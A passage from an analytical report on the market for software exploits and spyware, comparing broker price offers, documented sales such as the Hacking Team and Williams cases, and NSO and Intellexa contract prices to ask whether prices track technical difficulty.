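Even this comparison is imperfect, because the 2015 winner's chain survived a restart and the description of the Safari chain does not mention that ability. If Crowdfense would pay extra for it, 26 percent is too low. Both brokers asked for exclusive rights to previously unreported exploits, so exclusivity does not explain the difference.

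A broker's offers for the same app can differ widely depending on the type of exploit. In March 2025 Operation Zero offered up to $500,000 for a one-click Telegram exploit, $1.5 million for a zero-click exploit and $4 million for a full chain. Comparing the one-click offer from one year with the full-chain offer from another could therefore show an eightfold increase even if no price had changed.

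The choice of broker and starting date makes a similar difference:

| Comparison of top iPhone offers | Increase | Growth per year | After inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zerodium, November 2015, to Crowdfense zero-click, April 2024 | 14 times | 37% | 32% |
| Zerodium, November 2015, to Crowdfense one-click Safari chain, April 2024 | 7 times | 26% | 22% |
| Zerodium's temporary bounty, September 2015, to Crowdfense zero-click, April 2024 | 7 times | 25% | 21% |
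| Crowdfense, 2018, to Crowdfense zero-click, April 2024 | 2.3 times | 15% | 11% |
| Zerodium, November 2015, to Operation Zero, September 2023 | 40 times | 60% | 55% |

The Crowdfense comparison uses the same broker throughout, but it starts from Crowdfense's first offer, which the company may have set high to get noticed. The comparison that ends with Operation Zero relies on a single announcement. The one-click comparison is the best of the five for judging how offers for a given type of exploit changed, and it suggests that they rose by roughly a quarter each year. However, it compares attacks on iPhones from two different years, so the rise includes the effect of any increase in how hard iPhones were to attack.

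*Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* gives a growth rate of about 44 percent a year for brokers' published maximums in general, and attributes it to a 2022 conference paper by Dellago, Simpson and Woods, *Characterising 0-Day Exploit Brokers*. The compilation does not explain which brokers or targets the figure covers, or how the researchers calculated it. The paper predates Crowdfense's 2024 offers, so the rate should not be extended to them.

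Zerodium's iPhone prices make 44 percent plausible for the earlier period. They quadrupled between the lists of November 2015 and September 2019, which is also about 44 percent a year. The match may be a coincidence, and it depends on the end date. The price had already reached $2 million in January 2019, and ending the calculation there gives 55 percent a year.

Reporting errors can distort the trend just as badly. Security Affairs gave Zerodium's 2015 iOS price as $150,000 instead of $500,000, and a series starting from that figure would show growth of 58 percent a year up to 2024. HotHardware's list dropped a zero from several prices. The compilation begins its iPhone trend in 2007 with $50,000 that a buyer paid for a Linux exploit. A long, smooth price series is therefore worth very little without a source for each entry.

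### Why brokers publish prices

The most obvious reason for brokers to publish prices is to find sellers. When Zerodium published its first list, SecurityWeek interpreted it as an attempt to attract bug bounty hunters. Exodus's president also described his company's programme as a way to work with researchers around the world. From a public list, researchers without contacts can learn where to write, which targets the broker wants and what an exploit must do.

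Some of these researchers would not go to the software's maker anyway. Max Smeets, a scholar of cyber conflict, told Tech Monitor that many people who discover zero-days have awkward histories. He said they may not want to give a company like Microsoft their bank details, or may insist on being paid in a particular currency. Smeets thought brokers were useful for matching such sellers with buyers, but also had drawbacks.

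A high advertised maximum helps a broker recruit researchers without committing it to much. Zerodium said on its website that payment depended on the target's popularity and security and on the quality of the exploit. Crowdfense's stated range of $10,000 to $9 million commits it to even less. According to Security Affairs, the company said it would assess partial chains case by case and pay for them in proportion. A researcher attracted by the $9 million figure may end up negotiating over a component worth far less.

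A price list also advertises to customers by showing what kinds of access the broker hopes to supply. Crowdfense's launch announcement seems aimed at these customers. The company's director, Andrea Zapparoli Manzoni, said the market needed a "neutral, reliable, law-abiding" partner, and promised checks and guarantees for everyone involved. Those assurances would matter to a government official who has to justify buying from a new company, perhaps more than the prices would.

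Publicity is the third motive, and it weakens list prices as evidence more than the others do. A record offer brings press coverage, and the broker pays nothing unless somebody delivers the exploit. Operation Zero cited high demand when it announced its $20 million offer, but its known purchases were far cheaper.

A stated budget makes an offer somewhat more believable, because it implies how many top-priced exploits the broker could buy. Crowdfense's $10 million in 2018 would have covered three chains at $3 million each. Its $30 million in 2024 would cover four at $7 million, or three at $9 million. The budget and the top price have grown together, so the stated budget has only been enough for a few of the best chains. But a budget is also only an announcement, and Crowdfense has not shown how much it spent.

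Anyone can publish an offer. Krebs on Security (2026) investigated IRIS C2, a company that says it sells offensive hacking tools from McLean, Virginia, and advertises million-dollar payouts on its website. Two convicted felons run it, and their earlier ventures included fake intelligence companies. Its X account had nevertheless gained more than 4,000 followers since January 2025. An offer from such a company is not evidence of an exploit's price unless there is some evidence that the company can pay.

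That evidence is thin even for the best-known broker. SecurityWeek reported that one team won Zerodium's million-dollar bounty in 2015, while HotHardware wrote that the company had paid for three qualifying submissions before halving the price. Both accounts depend on what Zerodium chose to disclose.

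## What do completed exploit sales show?

Few completed exploit sales have a publicly known seller, product and price. One researcher wrote about his own sale, an intruder leaked a spyware vendor's e-mails, and US prosecutors caught a man selling stolen exploits. Journalists have also reported an FBI purchase and a line from a leaked intelligence budget. The agreed prices for single exploits run from $39,000 to $2 million. All are far below the record broker offers, but they don't show how to estimate a sale price from an offer.

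### A Linux exploit for $50,000

In the summer of 2005, Charlie Miller, who had worked for the US National Security Agency (NSA) for five years, found a flaw in a common Linux background program that let an attacker break in remotely. Before Miller could sell the exploit, the NSA had to decide whether his discovery was classified, which took more than eight months. After the agency cleared it in July 2006, a friend whose company had government contacts offered the exploit to several agencies in return for 10 percent of the sale price. One agency offered $10,000. Miller asked another for $80,000, and it agreed so quickly that he suspected he had asked for too little.

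The second agency would pay only if the exploit worked on a particular version of Linux, which it did not yet do. Miller handed over his code so that the agency could try to adapt it. After two weeks without an answer, he posted a hash of the exploit to a public mailing list. The hash, a short fingerprint of the file, did not reveal how the exploit worked but would let him prove later that he had written it. Three days later he settled for $50,000, whether or not the exploit worked on the version the agency wanted. The agency paid on 8 September 2006, six weeks after the first offer.

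Redmondmag's *Researchers Seek Cash for Software Flaws* (2007) also reported the $50,000, but it relied on Miller's account, so it does not independently confirm the sale. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* dates the sale to 2007, the year of Miller's paper, rather than 2006.

One agency's figure for the exploit was eight times the other's, although the higher figure came with a condition. Miller thought his own price might have been wrong by a factor of ten or more. The sale shows that an agency could buy a remote Linux exploit for $50,000 in 2006, but a better-informed seller might have got far more for it.

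His second attempt at a sale failed. In January 2007 he helped an acquaintance sell an exploit for Microsoft PowerPoint, which he guessed was worth $50,000 to a government or $20,000 to a company. Offers started at $5,000. A security company opened at $8,000 and agreed to $12,000, but by then Microsoft had released a patch. The patch came 24 days after the acquaintance found the flaw.

### What Hacking Team bought

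Hacking Team's leaked e-mails cover several purchases by the same company, which makes the prices easier to compare. Vitaliy Toropov supplied it with four exploits, all for Adobe Flash, a browser plug-in for video and games. According to Tsyrklevich, the company agreed to pay $45,000 for the first in October 2013, $40,000 for the second in January 2014 and $39,000 for the third in April 2015. The fourth was a free replacement for the third. Hacking Team therefore agreed to pay $124,000 for the four, an average of $31,000 each, without exclusive rights.

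The prices were similar, but the exploits lasted for very different periods. The first worked for about 17 months before Adobe patched the flaw, so it cost roughly $2,600 a month. The second was still working when the leak exposed it after 18 months. The third lasted less than a month. Hacking Team had worried that the first two flaws were so similar that Adobe might fix both at once. Toropov replied that in his experience Adobe never found similar bugs. He was right in this case, since Adobe fixed the first flaw in April 2015 but missed the second until the leak.

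The company's other known zero-day purchase was the Adobe Reader exploit from Netragard, for $80,500. The company also seems to have bought a fake Microsoft Office exploit from an Indian firm, but Tsyrklevich could not find the price.

Hacking Team also paid people directly to develop exploits, and those payments are closer to production cost than any sale price is. In 2014 it hired Eugene Ching's new Singapore firm, Qavar, for about $60,000 a year. Ching had already demonstrated an early version of an exploit for escaping a browser's sandbox on Windows. After several months of development, he delivered a finished version in April 2015 and received a bonus of about $20,000. Even counting the full year's fee, Hacking Team paid about $80,000 for the exploit. That total doesn't account for Ching's earlier work. In Netragard's e-mails, the non-exclusive price of a comparable exploit was $90,000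 to $120,000.

A second arrangement shows how much failed attempts can cost. Hacking Team paid Rosario Valotta, an Italian researcher, €3,500 a month to fuzz browsers, which means feeding them large numbers of malformed inputs until they crash. If the payments began in May 2013, when the relationship was already under way, they came to at least €28,000 by January 2014. Most of the crashes he found did not look exploitable. Hacking Team spent months on one promising Firefox crash without producing a working exploit. Vupen used the same bug to win a hacking contest in 2014, so the bug was worth much more to a team with the skill to exploit it.

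### The FBI's iPhone and the NSA's budget

In 2016 the FBI wanted to unlock the iPhone 5C of Syed Rizwan Farook, who had carried out a terrorist attack in San Bernardino, California. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits*, citing the Washington Post, says the FBI paid Azimuth Security $900,000 for a chain of exploits that got past the passcode. The price comes from journalists' reporting, not a published contract.

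Four months earlier, Zerodium had offered $500,000 in its first price list for a chain that took over an iPhone remotely. The FBI paid almost twice as much for a tool to use on a phone it already had. Zerodium's figure was the most a broker would pay a supplier, while the FBI's was what a final user paid. The FBI also needed to get into one particular phone, and may have had few other sellers to choose from.

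Netragard's founder, Adriel Desautels, had also described prices above Zerodium's first list, telling Hacking Team that an exclusive iPhone exploit could cost over a million dollars. He thought such exploits were overpriced. This was a broker's estimate, not a recorded sale, but it predates Zerodium's list. Public offers were therefore not always higher than private prices.

The 2013 US intelligence budget, which Edward Snowden leaked, included $25.1 million for the NSA's covert purchases of software vulnerabilities. The compilation, again citing the Washington Post, estimates that this would buy 100 to 600 exploits at $40,000 to $250,000 each. That range is the budget divided by assumed prices, and other assumptions give very different numbers. At the FBI's price of $900,000, the money would cover only about 28 purchases. Some companies instead sold subscriptions, at about $2.5 million a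 year for 25 zero-days. Ten of these would have used almost all of the $25.1 million and supplied 250 exploits. The NSA had a subscription with Vupen in 2012, but the price is hidden in the released contract.

The budget line is good evidence that the NSA expected to buy vulnerabilities regularly. It doesn't give the price of any single exploit, and it excludes whatever the agency spent finding flaws itself.

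### The Williams case

The most detailed recent figures come from the prosecution of Peter Williams, an Australian who had worked for his country's signals intelligence agency. He later joined one of the firms that became Trenchant, L3Harris's exploit developer, and was Trenchant's general manager from October 2024. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty* says he stole at least eight "cyber-exploit components" that the company meant to sell only to the US government and selected allies.

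Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025) describes the contracts, drawing on a court document. In April 2022, Williams wrote to a Russian broker under the name John Taylor and agreed to sell the first item for about $240,000 in cryptocurrency. He copied code from Trenchant's isolated network onto a portable drive, removed anything that pointed to him or the company, and sent it encrypted to the buyer. He signed a separate contract for each item. The broker promised an initial payment once it confirmed that the code worked, and further payments if the code kept working. In one case, Williams also agreed to provide at least three months of support at $10,000 a month.

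Prices are public for three of the eight items:

| Item | Contract date | Price | Known terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | April 2022 | About $240,000 | Further payments after testing and for updates |
| Item 2 | December 2023 | $2 million | Not public in detail |
| Item 8 | June 2025 | $500,000 | $300,000 first, then two payments of $100,000 |

The contracts promised more than $4 million in total, which leaves roughly $1.3 million for the other five items, or about $250,000 each. Williams received about $1.3 million for all eight. Zero Day reports that this figure in the court document covers only initial payments, so he may have collected somewhat more.

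In October 2024 Trenchant learned that a foreign broker had some of its code. The company put Williams in charge of its internal investigation, and at the end of it fired one of his subordinates. Williams signed the Item 8 contract while the FBI was running its own investigation, and delivered the code days before its agents interviewed him. In August 2025 the agents confronted him with the contracts and payment receipts, and he confessed.

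Williams pleaded guilty to two counts of theft of trade secrets on 29 October 2025. On 24 February 2026, a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison and three years of supervised release, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia (*Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*). The compilation dates the sentence to October 2025, the month of the plea, and the start of the sales to 2020, two years before Williams contacted the broker.

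Official accounts also differ on when the thefts ended. The U.S. Attorney's Office says they continued through August 2025. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Information* (2025), the formal charge, covers April 2022 to June 2025 and includes Items 1 to 7 in its first count. June is the safer date for the last sale, because the last known contract and delivery were that month and Williams confessed in August.

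The exploits' value to Trenchant is much less certain than what Williams received for them. Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* reports that Williams told the FBI that Items 1 and 3 alone were worth about $35 million. Prosecutors then asked for $35 million in restitution. Zero Day reported that in May 2026 the judge ordered Williams to pay $10 million to Trenchant and its parent company, on top of $1.3 million he already owed. The $10 million is compensation to the two companies, not the price of any exploit. Trenchant could sell the same tool to several allied governments, so its lost revenue could easily exceed what one broker would pay for one copy.

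### The sanctions

On the day of the sentencing, the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Exploit Broker Network* (2026) named the buyer as Operation Zero. The Treasury sanctioned the company (legally Matrix LLC), its owner Sergey Zelenyuk, and five associated people and businesses. It says Operation Zero sold the stolen tools to at least one unauthorised user. Williams had noticed a South Korean broker using code he had sold to the Russians, and he then sold the Russians at least one more item.

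The State Department imposed separate sanctions under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, the first under that law. According to its *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026), Zelenyuk had set up a company in the United Arab Emirates, probably in part to get around US sanctions on Russian bank accounts.

The Treasury also sanctioned Advance Security Solutions, an exploit broker operating in the United Arab Emirates and Uzbekistan, whose founder had previously worked with Operation Zero. It appears to be the start-up, usually spelled Advanced Security Solutions, that offered $20 million for smartphone exploits in August 2025. If so, the two $20 million offers came from connected people, which makes the second weak evidence that rival buyers independently arrived at the same price.

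### Did Operation Zero pay far less than it offered?

Williams received $1.3 million, an average of $162,500 for each of the eight exploits. Operation Zero's top advertised price was $20 million. The compilation uses this comparison to illustrate its rule that brokers usually pay 30 to 70 percent of their advertised maximum. But $162,500 is less than 1 percent of $20 million, so the example does not fit the rule, and the compilation cites no other evidence where it states the rule.

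The two sides agreed on a higher average price than $162,500, about $500,000 per item. Later payments depended on the code continuing to work, and the confession came before the last payment for Item 8 was due. Using the agreed prices reduces the ratio of the $20 million offer to the average price from 123 to 40. For Item 2, which was priced at $2 million, the ratio is 10. Operation Zero announced the $20 million offer in September 2023, more than a year after it agreed to buy Item 1, so that sale cannot show whether the company honoured the offer.

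The products may have been very different too. The $20 million was for a full phone chain. Prosecutors never said which software the stolen items attacked, and Trenchant sold complete tools and individual components. Williams's lawyer said Williams had picked the products he thought least likely to cause harm. The U.S. Attorney called them "incredibly powerful" and said they could have given Russia access to millions of devices, but a powerful component can still sell for much less than the chain it belongs to.

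Theft also affects the price, because Trenchant had already paid for the work and Williams would profit at any price. His prices therefore do not set an upper limit on production cost, as an honest developer's would. Operation Zero may not have known who John Taylor was, so it is unclear whether it demanded a discount for stolen goods. Prosecutors say Williams chose the company because it paid the highest rates on the open market.

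The best direct comparison between an offer and a sale in the case, however, suggests that Operation Zero may have agreed to its full advertised price for Item 2. The court document says that the $2 million price "was consistent with a public bug bounty" that the buyer had advertised in September 2023, which could mean the list price for the same type of exploit. But Zero Day reads the September announcement as a range from $200,000 to $20 million, and almost any large contract would be consistent with that. The case shows that nobody should treat $20 million as a sale price, but it does not show how much less than its list price Operation Zero pays for a given product.

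### Asking prices and agreed prices

Negotiations over a single exploit avoid most of these problems because the product stays nearly the same from the first price to the last. Both prices are known for two cases in Hacking Team's e-mails and for Miller's Linux sale.

| Exploit | Seller's first price | Agreed price | Reduction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe Reader, from Netragard | $100,000 | $80,500 | 19.5% | Sold |
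| Windows sandbox bypass, from Vulnerabilities Brokerage International | $150,000 | $95,000 | 37% | Apparently never completed |
| Linux, from Miller | $80,000 | $50,000 | 37.5% | Sold without the original condition |

The Reader exploit is the best of the three, but even its reduction is uncertain. Netragard offered an optional sandbox bypass with it, and Tsyrklevich thinks Hacking Team probably bought the exploit without one. If the $100,000 included the bypass, part of the reduction was for leaving it out. Netragard's June 2014 catalogue also listed the exploit at $90,000 for non-exclusive use, and the reduction from that price was only about 11 percent.

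The Windows deal had reached detailed terms, with half the money due at the start and the rest in four monthly payments. But the e-mails stopped before testing began, and the broker kept listing the exploit as available, which it could not have done after an exclusive sale. The compilation still counts the $95,000 as a confirmed sale. It also counts a pair of exploits priced at about $200,000, though Hacking Team lost interest when it heard the price. Mistakes like these make the market look larger and more expensive than the e-mails show.

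The agency would have paid Miller $80,000 only if his exploit worked on its chosen version of Linux. It instead paid $50,000 and took the risk that the exploit would not work on that version, so some of the $30,000 difference is the price of that risk.

Reductions of 11 to 37 percent are far smaller than the 99 percent that the Operation Zero comparison seems to show. But they don't show how far brokers' payments fall below their list prices, because sellers ask for a high price and expect to come down, while a broker's list price is a maximum that most exploits would not earn. Taking 20 or 30 percent off Crowdfense's $7 million would therefore not estimate what the company pays for an iPhone chain.

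Buyers can also refuse a price. Hacking Team considered a $105,000 Flash exploit from Netragard for a customer in Luxembourg, then bought one of Toropov's for less than half as much. Netragard's exploit included a sandbox bypass, but Toropov's also worked on Macs. Hacking Team turned down COSEINC, a Singapore firm that wanted about $360,000 for an exploit that only raised an attacker's privileges in Internet Explorer. Tsyrklevich calls that price exorbitant. An analyst with only the sellers' catalogues would see both prices but not know that Hacking Team had refused them.

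### Which sales become public

Hacking Team had poor access to the best exploits. Many exploit developers sold only to governments, and Vupen reserved its iPhone exploits for certain clients. The established firms that would deal with it mostly offered old or overpriced exploits. Vupen told Hacking Team that good exploits cost about $100,000 each and were not worth selling to its customers for $50,000. The e-mails therefore cover the cheaper end of the market from 2013 to 2015. They include no completed purchase of a phone exploit, so they can't be used to check the broker offers that have risen the most.

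Court records are likely to contain thefts and other illegal deals, because prosecutors have nothing to charge when a contractor lawfully sells to an allied government. The records also leave out the details an analyst needs most. In the Williams case, the court sealed the statements describing the tools and the harm from their sale, according to Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*. The public learned the contract prices of three items but not what any of them attacked.

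News coverage probably has the opposite bias, because large sums and famous cases attract reporters. The FBI's $900,000 purchase became public because the dispute over Farook's phone was national news. Smaller, routine deals seldom make the news. Netragard's sales in its early years averaged only $17,000 to $18,000, with one at $200,000, according to the compilation, which cites a 2008 magazine report second-hand.

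Sellers also react to exposure. After the leak, Netragard closed its exploit-buying programme, explaining in *Exploit Acquisition Program Shut Down* that it could not adequately check the ethics and intentions of new buyers. It later reopened the programme. The leak also included other firms' catalogues, because Hacking Team had a habit of forwarding encrypted messages without encryption. This gave sellers a reason to tell their next customers less in writing.

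## What do spyware contracts say about the cost of hacking?

Hacking Team bought exploits for the surveillance product it sold to governments. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* puts the company's revenue from 2003 to 2015 at about €40 million, from 70 government customers. Hacking Team could use a single $40,000 exploit for many of those customers. The price of a spyware contract therefore covers a share of the cost of several exploits, along with software, servers and support.

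The best evidence on spyware contracts comes from NSO Group, the maker of Pegasus. In 2019 WhatsApp and its owner, Meta, sued NSO over attacks on about 1,400 WhatsApp users. The lawsuit made NSO's internal documents and its executives' testimony public.

### What the customer gets

Before delivery, NSO tells the customer how large the server room must be and how much cooling and electricity it needs. NSO's staff then inspect the room, install and test the servers, and connect them to the company's monitoring centre. Ramon Eshkar, a senior vice president, described these steps in testimony that Meta published as a *Designation List Report* (2025).

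The servers on the customer's premises run the operators' dashboard and store the data taken from phones. NSO runs the network that delivers the attacks, according to Amnesty International's *Inside Pegasus* (2026), an analysis of the court documents. NSO also sets up separate anonymous accounts and web domains for each customer, to make attacks harder to trace.

An operator often needs only the target's phone number. The system detects whether the phone is an iPhone or Android, whether it is switched on, which country it is in and which apps it has. It then checks the target against the customer's licence, which limits how many people the customer may target, how many phones it may infect at once and in which countries. A customer can pay for more countries if NSO approves.

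Customers do not choose the exploit. Yaron Shohat, NSO's chief executive, testified in another *Designation List Report* (2025) that customers do not care which exploit the system uses as long as they get the intelligence they need.

NSO is responsible for replacing broken exploits. In December 2018 a WhatsApp change stopped an infection method that NSO called Hummingbird, and its researchers got the method working again. After another WhatsApp change in May 2019, Eshkar told colleagues that NSO was withdrawing the method because any new attempt would fail and leave traces. Staff were to inform customers, work out the effect on expected deals and prepare the "next solution". So NSO pays for the replacement, but its customers have to do without the broken method until the new one is ready.

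### The price list reported in 2016

In 2016 the New York Times reported the prices in one of NSO's commercial proposals. According to Security Affairs, which quoted the article, installation cost $500,000 and spying on ten iPhones or ten Android phones cost another $650,000. Maintenance cost 17 percent of the total price every year after that. With installation included, the first ten iPhones or Android phones cost

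($500,000 + $650,000) / 10 = $115,000 each.

Customers could then add targets at a falling price:

| Extra targets | Price | Price per target |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $150,000 | $15,000 |
| 20 | $250,000 | $12,500 |
| 50 | $500,000 | $10,000 |
| 100 | $800,000 | $8,000 |

NSO charged 14 times as much per phone to hack the first ten phones as to hack a further hundred, although it could use the same exploits on all of them. A customer that paid to hack all 110 would have spent $1.95 million, or about $17,700 a phone.

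The $115,000 and $8,000 figures are prices per phone, not the cost of an exploit. The $115,000 includes a tenth of the installation fee, and no customer could pay that price to hack just one phone. In September 2016 Zerodium offered up to $1.5 million for one iPhone exploit chain, which is more than NSO's whole $1.15 million package. NSO could charge less than the price of a chain because other customers were paying for the same exploits. The $8,000 is the price of hacking one more phone with exploits NSO already has.

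The list also hides differences in difficulty between phones. NSO charged the same for iPhones and Android phones, while Zerodium's top offer for an iPhone chain was more than seven times its offer for an Android chain. Five BlackBerrys cost $500,000, or $100,000 each, compared with $65,000 for each iPhone before the installation fee. BlackBerrys may have been harder to hack, but they were also much less common by then, so NSO had fewer targets from which to recover its costs. (*Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* lists ten BlackBerrys for the same money, which conflicts with the passage that Security Affairs quotes.)

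### What NSO charged later

Meta's *Designation List Report* (2025) covers testimony by Sarit Bizinsky Gil, NSO's vice president of global business operations, about the company's prices from 2018 to 2020. Gil put the standard European price at around $7 million for 15 concurrent targets. That price covered only "triggered" attacks, which require the victim to click. Zero-click attacks could add $1 million to $1.5 million, and use outside the customer's country could add perhaps $1 million to $2 million. Gil gave these figures from memory and stressed that they were not exact.

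With both extras, a European customer would have paid $9 million to $10.5 million, or $600,000 to $700,000 for each of the 15 phones it could monitor at once. The cost per person may be much lower, because a customer that finishes with one phone can move on to another, up to the licence's limit on targets. If the customer monitored 30 people, 15 at a time, the basic $7 million price would be $233,000 a person instead of $467,000.

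Under the 2016 list, 20 iPhones would have cost $1.3 million. NSO's later European price was more than five times that, for fewer phones. The two prices are a poor test of whether phones became harder to hack in the meantime, because the 2016 proposal was for one customer, priced each type of phone separately, and may have counted targets differently.

The extra charge for zero-click attacks was 14 to 21 percent of the basic price. The gap in broker offers was larger. In August 2017 Zerodium offered 50 percent more for a zero-click iPhone chain than for a one-click chain. Gil explained the charge by the age of the contracts, though it looks like a price for a specific technical ability. Many long-standing customers had signed before NSO had any zero-click methods, so the company could sell them the ability as an extra. Because every customer that wanted the ability paid separately, the charge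 to any one of them is a poor guide to what it cost to develop. Ten customers paying $1 million each, for example, would bring NSO $10 million.

Prices also varied widely between governments. Mexico's government disclosed that federal agencies spent $61 million on Pegasus under 31 contracts from 2011 to 2018, according to *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits*, which cites the Associated Press. The attorney general's office alone agreed to pay $32 million in 2014. If the $61 million includes that contract, the other 30 averaged just under $1 million each. The compilation also lists a $55 million sale to Saudi Arabia in 2017, but rates the evidence as weaker because it comes from one newspaper's anonymous sources. The CIA and FBI together paid NSO $7.6 million, according to The Times of Israel's *Israel’s NSO ordered to pay Meta $168 million*.

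An iPhone in Riyadh is no harder to hack than the same model in Mexico City, so the differences in price must come mostly from the number of targets, the permitted countries, the extras and how much each government was willing to pay. Resellers can also add a lot to the price. In 2015 Ghana's communications regulator agreed to pay a reseller $8 million for a Pegasus system that NSO had priced at $5.5 million, a markup of 45 percent.

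### Spreading the cost of exploits

NSO spends "tens of millions of dollars annually" on ways to infect phones through messaging apps, browsers and operating systems, according to Meta's *Winning the Fight Against Spyware Merchant NSO* (2025). Meta was NSO's opponent in court, but it presents the figure as NSO's own admission. The money pays for a whole research programme, including work that fails.

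An invented vendor shows how such spending turns into a much smaller cost per customer. The vendor always needs two working exploit chains, one for iPhones and one for Android phones. Each chain costs $3 million to produce and lasts nine months before a patch stops it, so the vendor spends

2 × (12 / 9) × $3 million = $8 million a year.

With 40 customers, this comes to $200,000 each. If hardening doubled the production cost of both chains, the cost per customer would rise by $200,000 a year. That is less than 3 percent of a $7 million contract, and the vendor might not change its price.

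Adding customers does not always reduce the cost for each of them, because every attack is another chance for somebody to discover the exploit. If the invented vendor doubled its customers to 80 and its chains then lasted half as long, each customer's share would still be $200,000. NSO tries to limit this risk with an internal system that, according to Amnesty International, restricts how often a customer can target the same person and sets a minimum wait between attempts. The price of an extra target may partly reflect the added risk to every other customer's access.

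CTech's *Inside NSO's WhatsApp hack* reports that Meta estimated NSO's revenue from attacks through WhatsApp between the second quarter of 2018 and the second quarter of 2020 at $61.71 million. Meta estimated the profit at between $21.31 million and $40.24 million, depending on how much of NSO's research and development it attributed to WhatsApp. Subtracting profit from revenue leaves costs of between $21.47 million and $40.4 million. That range is about $19 million wide, even though Meta had some of NSO's own data.

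The $61.71 million in revenue is not the value of one exploit either. CTech attributes it to a single vulnerability, but the testimony suggests it came from a series of exploits. Meta's lawyers named three WhatsApp methods, called Eden, Heaven and Erised, and NSO had to repair at least one method during the period.

Large contracts have not always covered NSO's costs. CTech reported, based on court filings and Shohat's testimony, that the company lost $9 million in 2023 and $12 million in 2024. Outsiders therefore cannot assume that the price of a spyware contract exceeds the vendor's average cost of serving a customer.

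### Where the WhatsApp case stands

WhatsApp won its case against NSO, and in May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp and Meta $444,719 in compensation and about $167 million in punitive damages. That October, Judge Phyllis Hamilton cut the punitive damages to $4 million and barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users (Kovacs, 2025, *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*). NSO had warned the judge that such an order could force it out of business, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. It appealed in November 2025, and the appeal was apparently still undecided in early December 2026.

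The judge refused to suspend the order during the appeal. *Stay Of Injunction Pending Appeal Denied In Meta Fraud Suit* (Mealey's, 2025) gives the final judgment as $4,447,190. In May 2026, the Committee to Protect Journalists and ten other organisations filed a brief with the appeals court supporting the ban (CPJ, 2026).

WhatsApp also accused NSO of violating the ban. It reported 23 new accounts that it linked to NSO's testing, but withheld details of how it found them, to protect its detection methods. On 16 October 2026, Hamilton found the evidence insufficient and declined to hold NSO in contempt (Smalley, 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*).

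If the ban survives the appeal, NSO will have to reach phones by routes other than WhatsApp. Those routes may cost more, which could affect prices even if WhatsApp is no harder to exploit than before.

### Predator and i-Soon

Intellexa sells a rival product called Predator. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* lists leaked Predator offers of €8 million and €13.6 million, both from around 2022, and another of €16 million for unlimited infections and ten phones monitored at once. The €16 million offer needs checking against the original document, because the compilation gives the same price for a proposal by another spyware vendor, Candiru, and the two may have been confused. These are all offers, so a customer may have paid less or bought nothing.

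The compilation also itemizes some of Intellexa's prices. A successful infection cost about €9,000, close to NSO's $8,000 for an extra target in 2016. Adding five countries cost €1.2 million, and the ability to keep the spyware on a phone after a restart cost €3 million.

The €3 million is the closest these contracts come to a price for one technical step. A customer without the add-on would have to infect a phone again after each restart. At €9,000 an infection, €3 million would pay for 333 new infections, or 33 for each of ten phones. A customer might still prefer the add-on, because every new infection risks failure or discovery. The price therefore depends on both how hard the step is and how much trouble it saves the customer. As with NSO's zero-click charge, Intellexa could also sell the same work to several customers.

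i-Soon, the Chinese contractor, sold the result of a hack and used whatever method worked. It charged $10,000 to $75,000 for each mailbox, and the compilation adds a price of $55,000 for breaking into Vietnam's economy ministry. Access to a ministry could thus cost less than access to one well-protected or especially valuable mailbox. Neither price reveals which method i-Soon used.

The low prices still suggest that a Chinese agency could get some foreign e-mail for less than the price of many single exploits. They are not evidence that exploits for mail servers were cheap, because a contractor would try easier methods before using a valuable exploit on a $10,000 job.

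### Buying instead of building

Contract prices are direct evidence of what a government without its own hackers must pay for a working service. NSO's package for ten iPhones or ten Android phones cost $1.15 million in 2016, and its standard European system later cost about $7 million. In *Makings of the Market* (Roberts and Schroeder, 2023), Roberts argued that buying such tools is affordable compared with building them at home, and gave Hungary and Greece as examples of governments that bought spyware despite having no large hacking programmes.

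NSO's figures give a rough idea of the saving. If the 17 percent maintenance fee still applied, a $7 million system would cost about $11.8 million over five years. Research at $20 million a year, the lowest amount that "tens of millions" could mean, would cost $100 million over the same period. The comparison exaggerates the saving, since a government with a few targets would not need NSO's full range of exploits. It could also buy individual exploits from brokers, though it would then need staff to use and maintain them.

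The price is also available only to approved buyers. NSO can refuse to sell to a government, and the export authorities can most likely block a sale too. A criminal group or a state under sanctions might have to pay far more for similar access, or might not find a seller.

Contract prices cannot show how difficult any one technical step is, because the vendor can change the steps and still deliver what the customer wants. Suppose a new iPhone defence made escaping the sandbox three times as expensive. NSO could spread the cost over its customers, attack through a different app, or infect the phones of people close to the target instead. Amnesty International found that NSO's training material suggests this last approach when a target is too careful to attack directly. The customer might get much the same information for the same price, even though the target's own phone had become far harder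 to hack.

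## Do prices rise and fall with technical difficulty?

The price of a single exploit should follow difficulty more closely than the price of a spyware contract, because it covers fewer costs and fewer customers share them. People in the trade have explained why exploits became scarcer or more plentiful on a few occasions. These episodes are the best available tests of whether prices follow difficulty.

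### The iPhone glut of 2019 and 2020

When Zerodium offered more for an Android chain than for an iPhone chain in September 2019, its founder, Chaouki Bekrar, said the reason was supply. Many researchers had switched to hacking iPhones full time, he said, and Zerodium was receiving so many Safari and iMessage chains that it had started to refuse some. According to AppleInsider's *Exploit resellers report glut of iOS vulnerabilities*, Crowdfense's director agreed there was a glut but did not think all the chains were good enough for intelligence work. Android, meanwhile, was becoming harder to hack. In *Android exploits commanding higher price than ever before* (2019), CERT-EU credited this to development teams at Google and Samsung, and thought the release of Android 10, which possibly nobody had hacked yet, had also pushed up the price.

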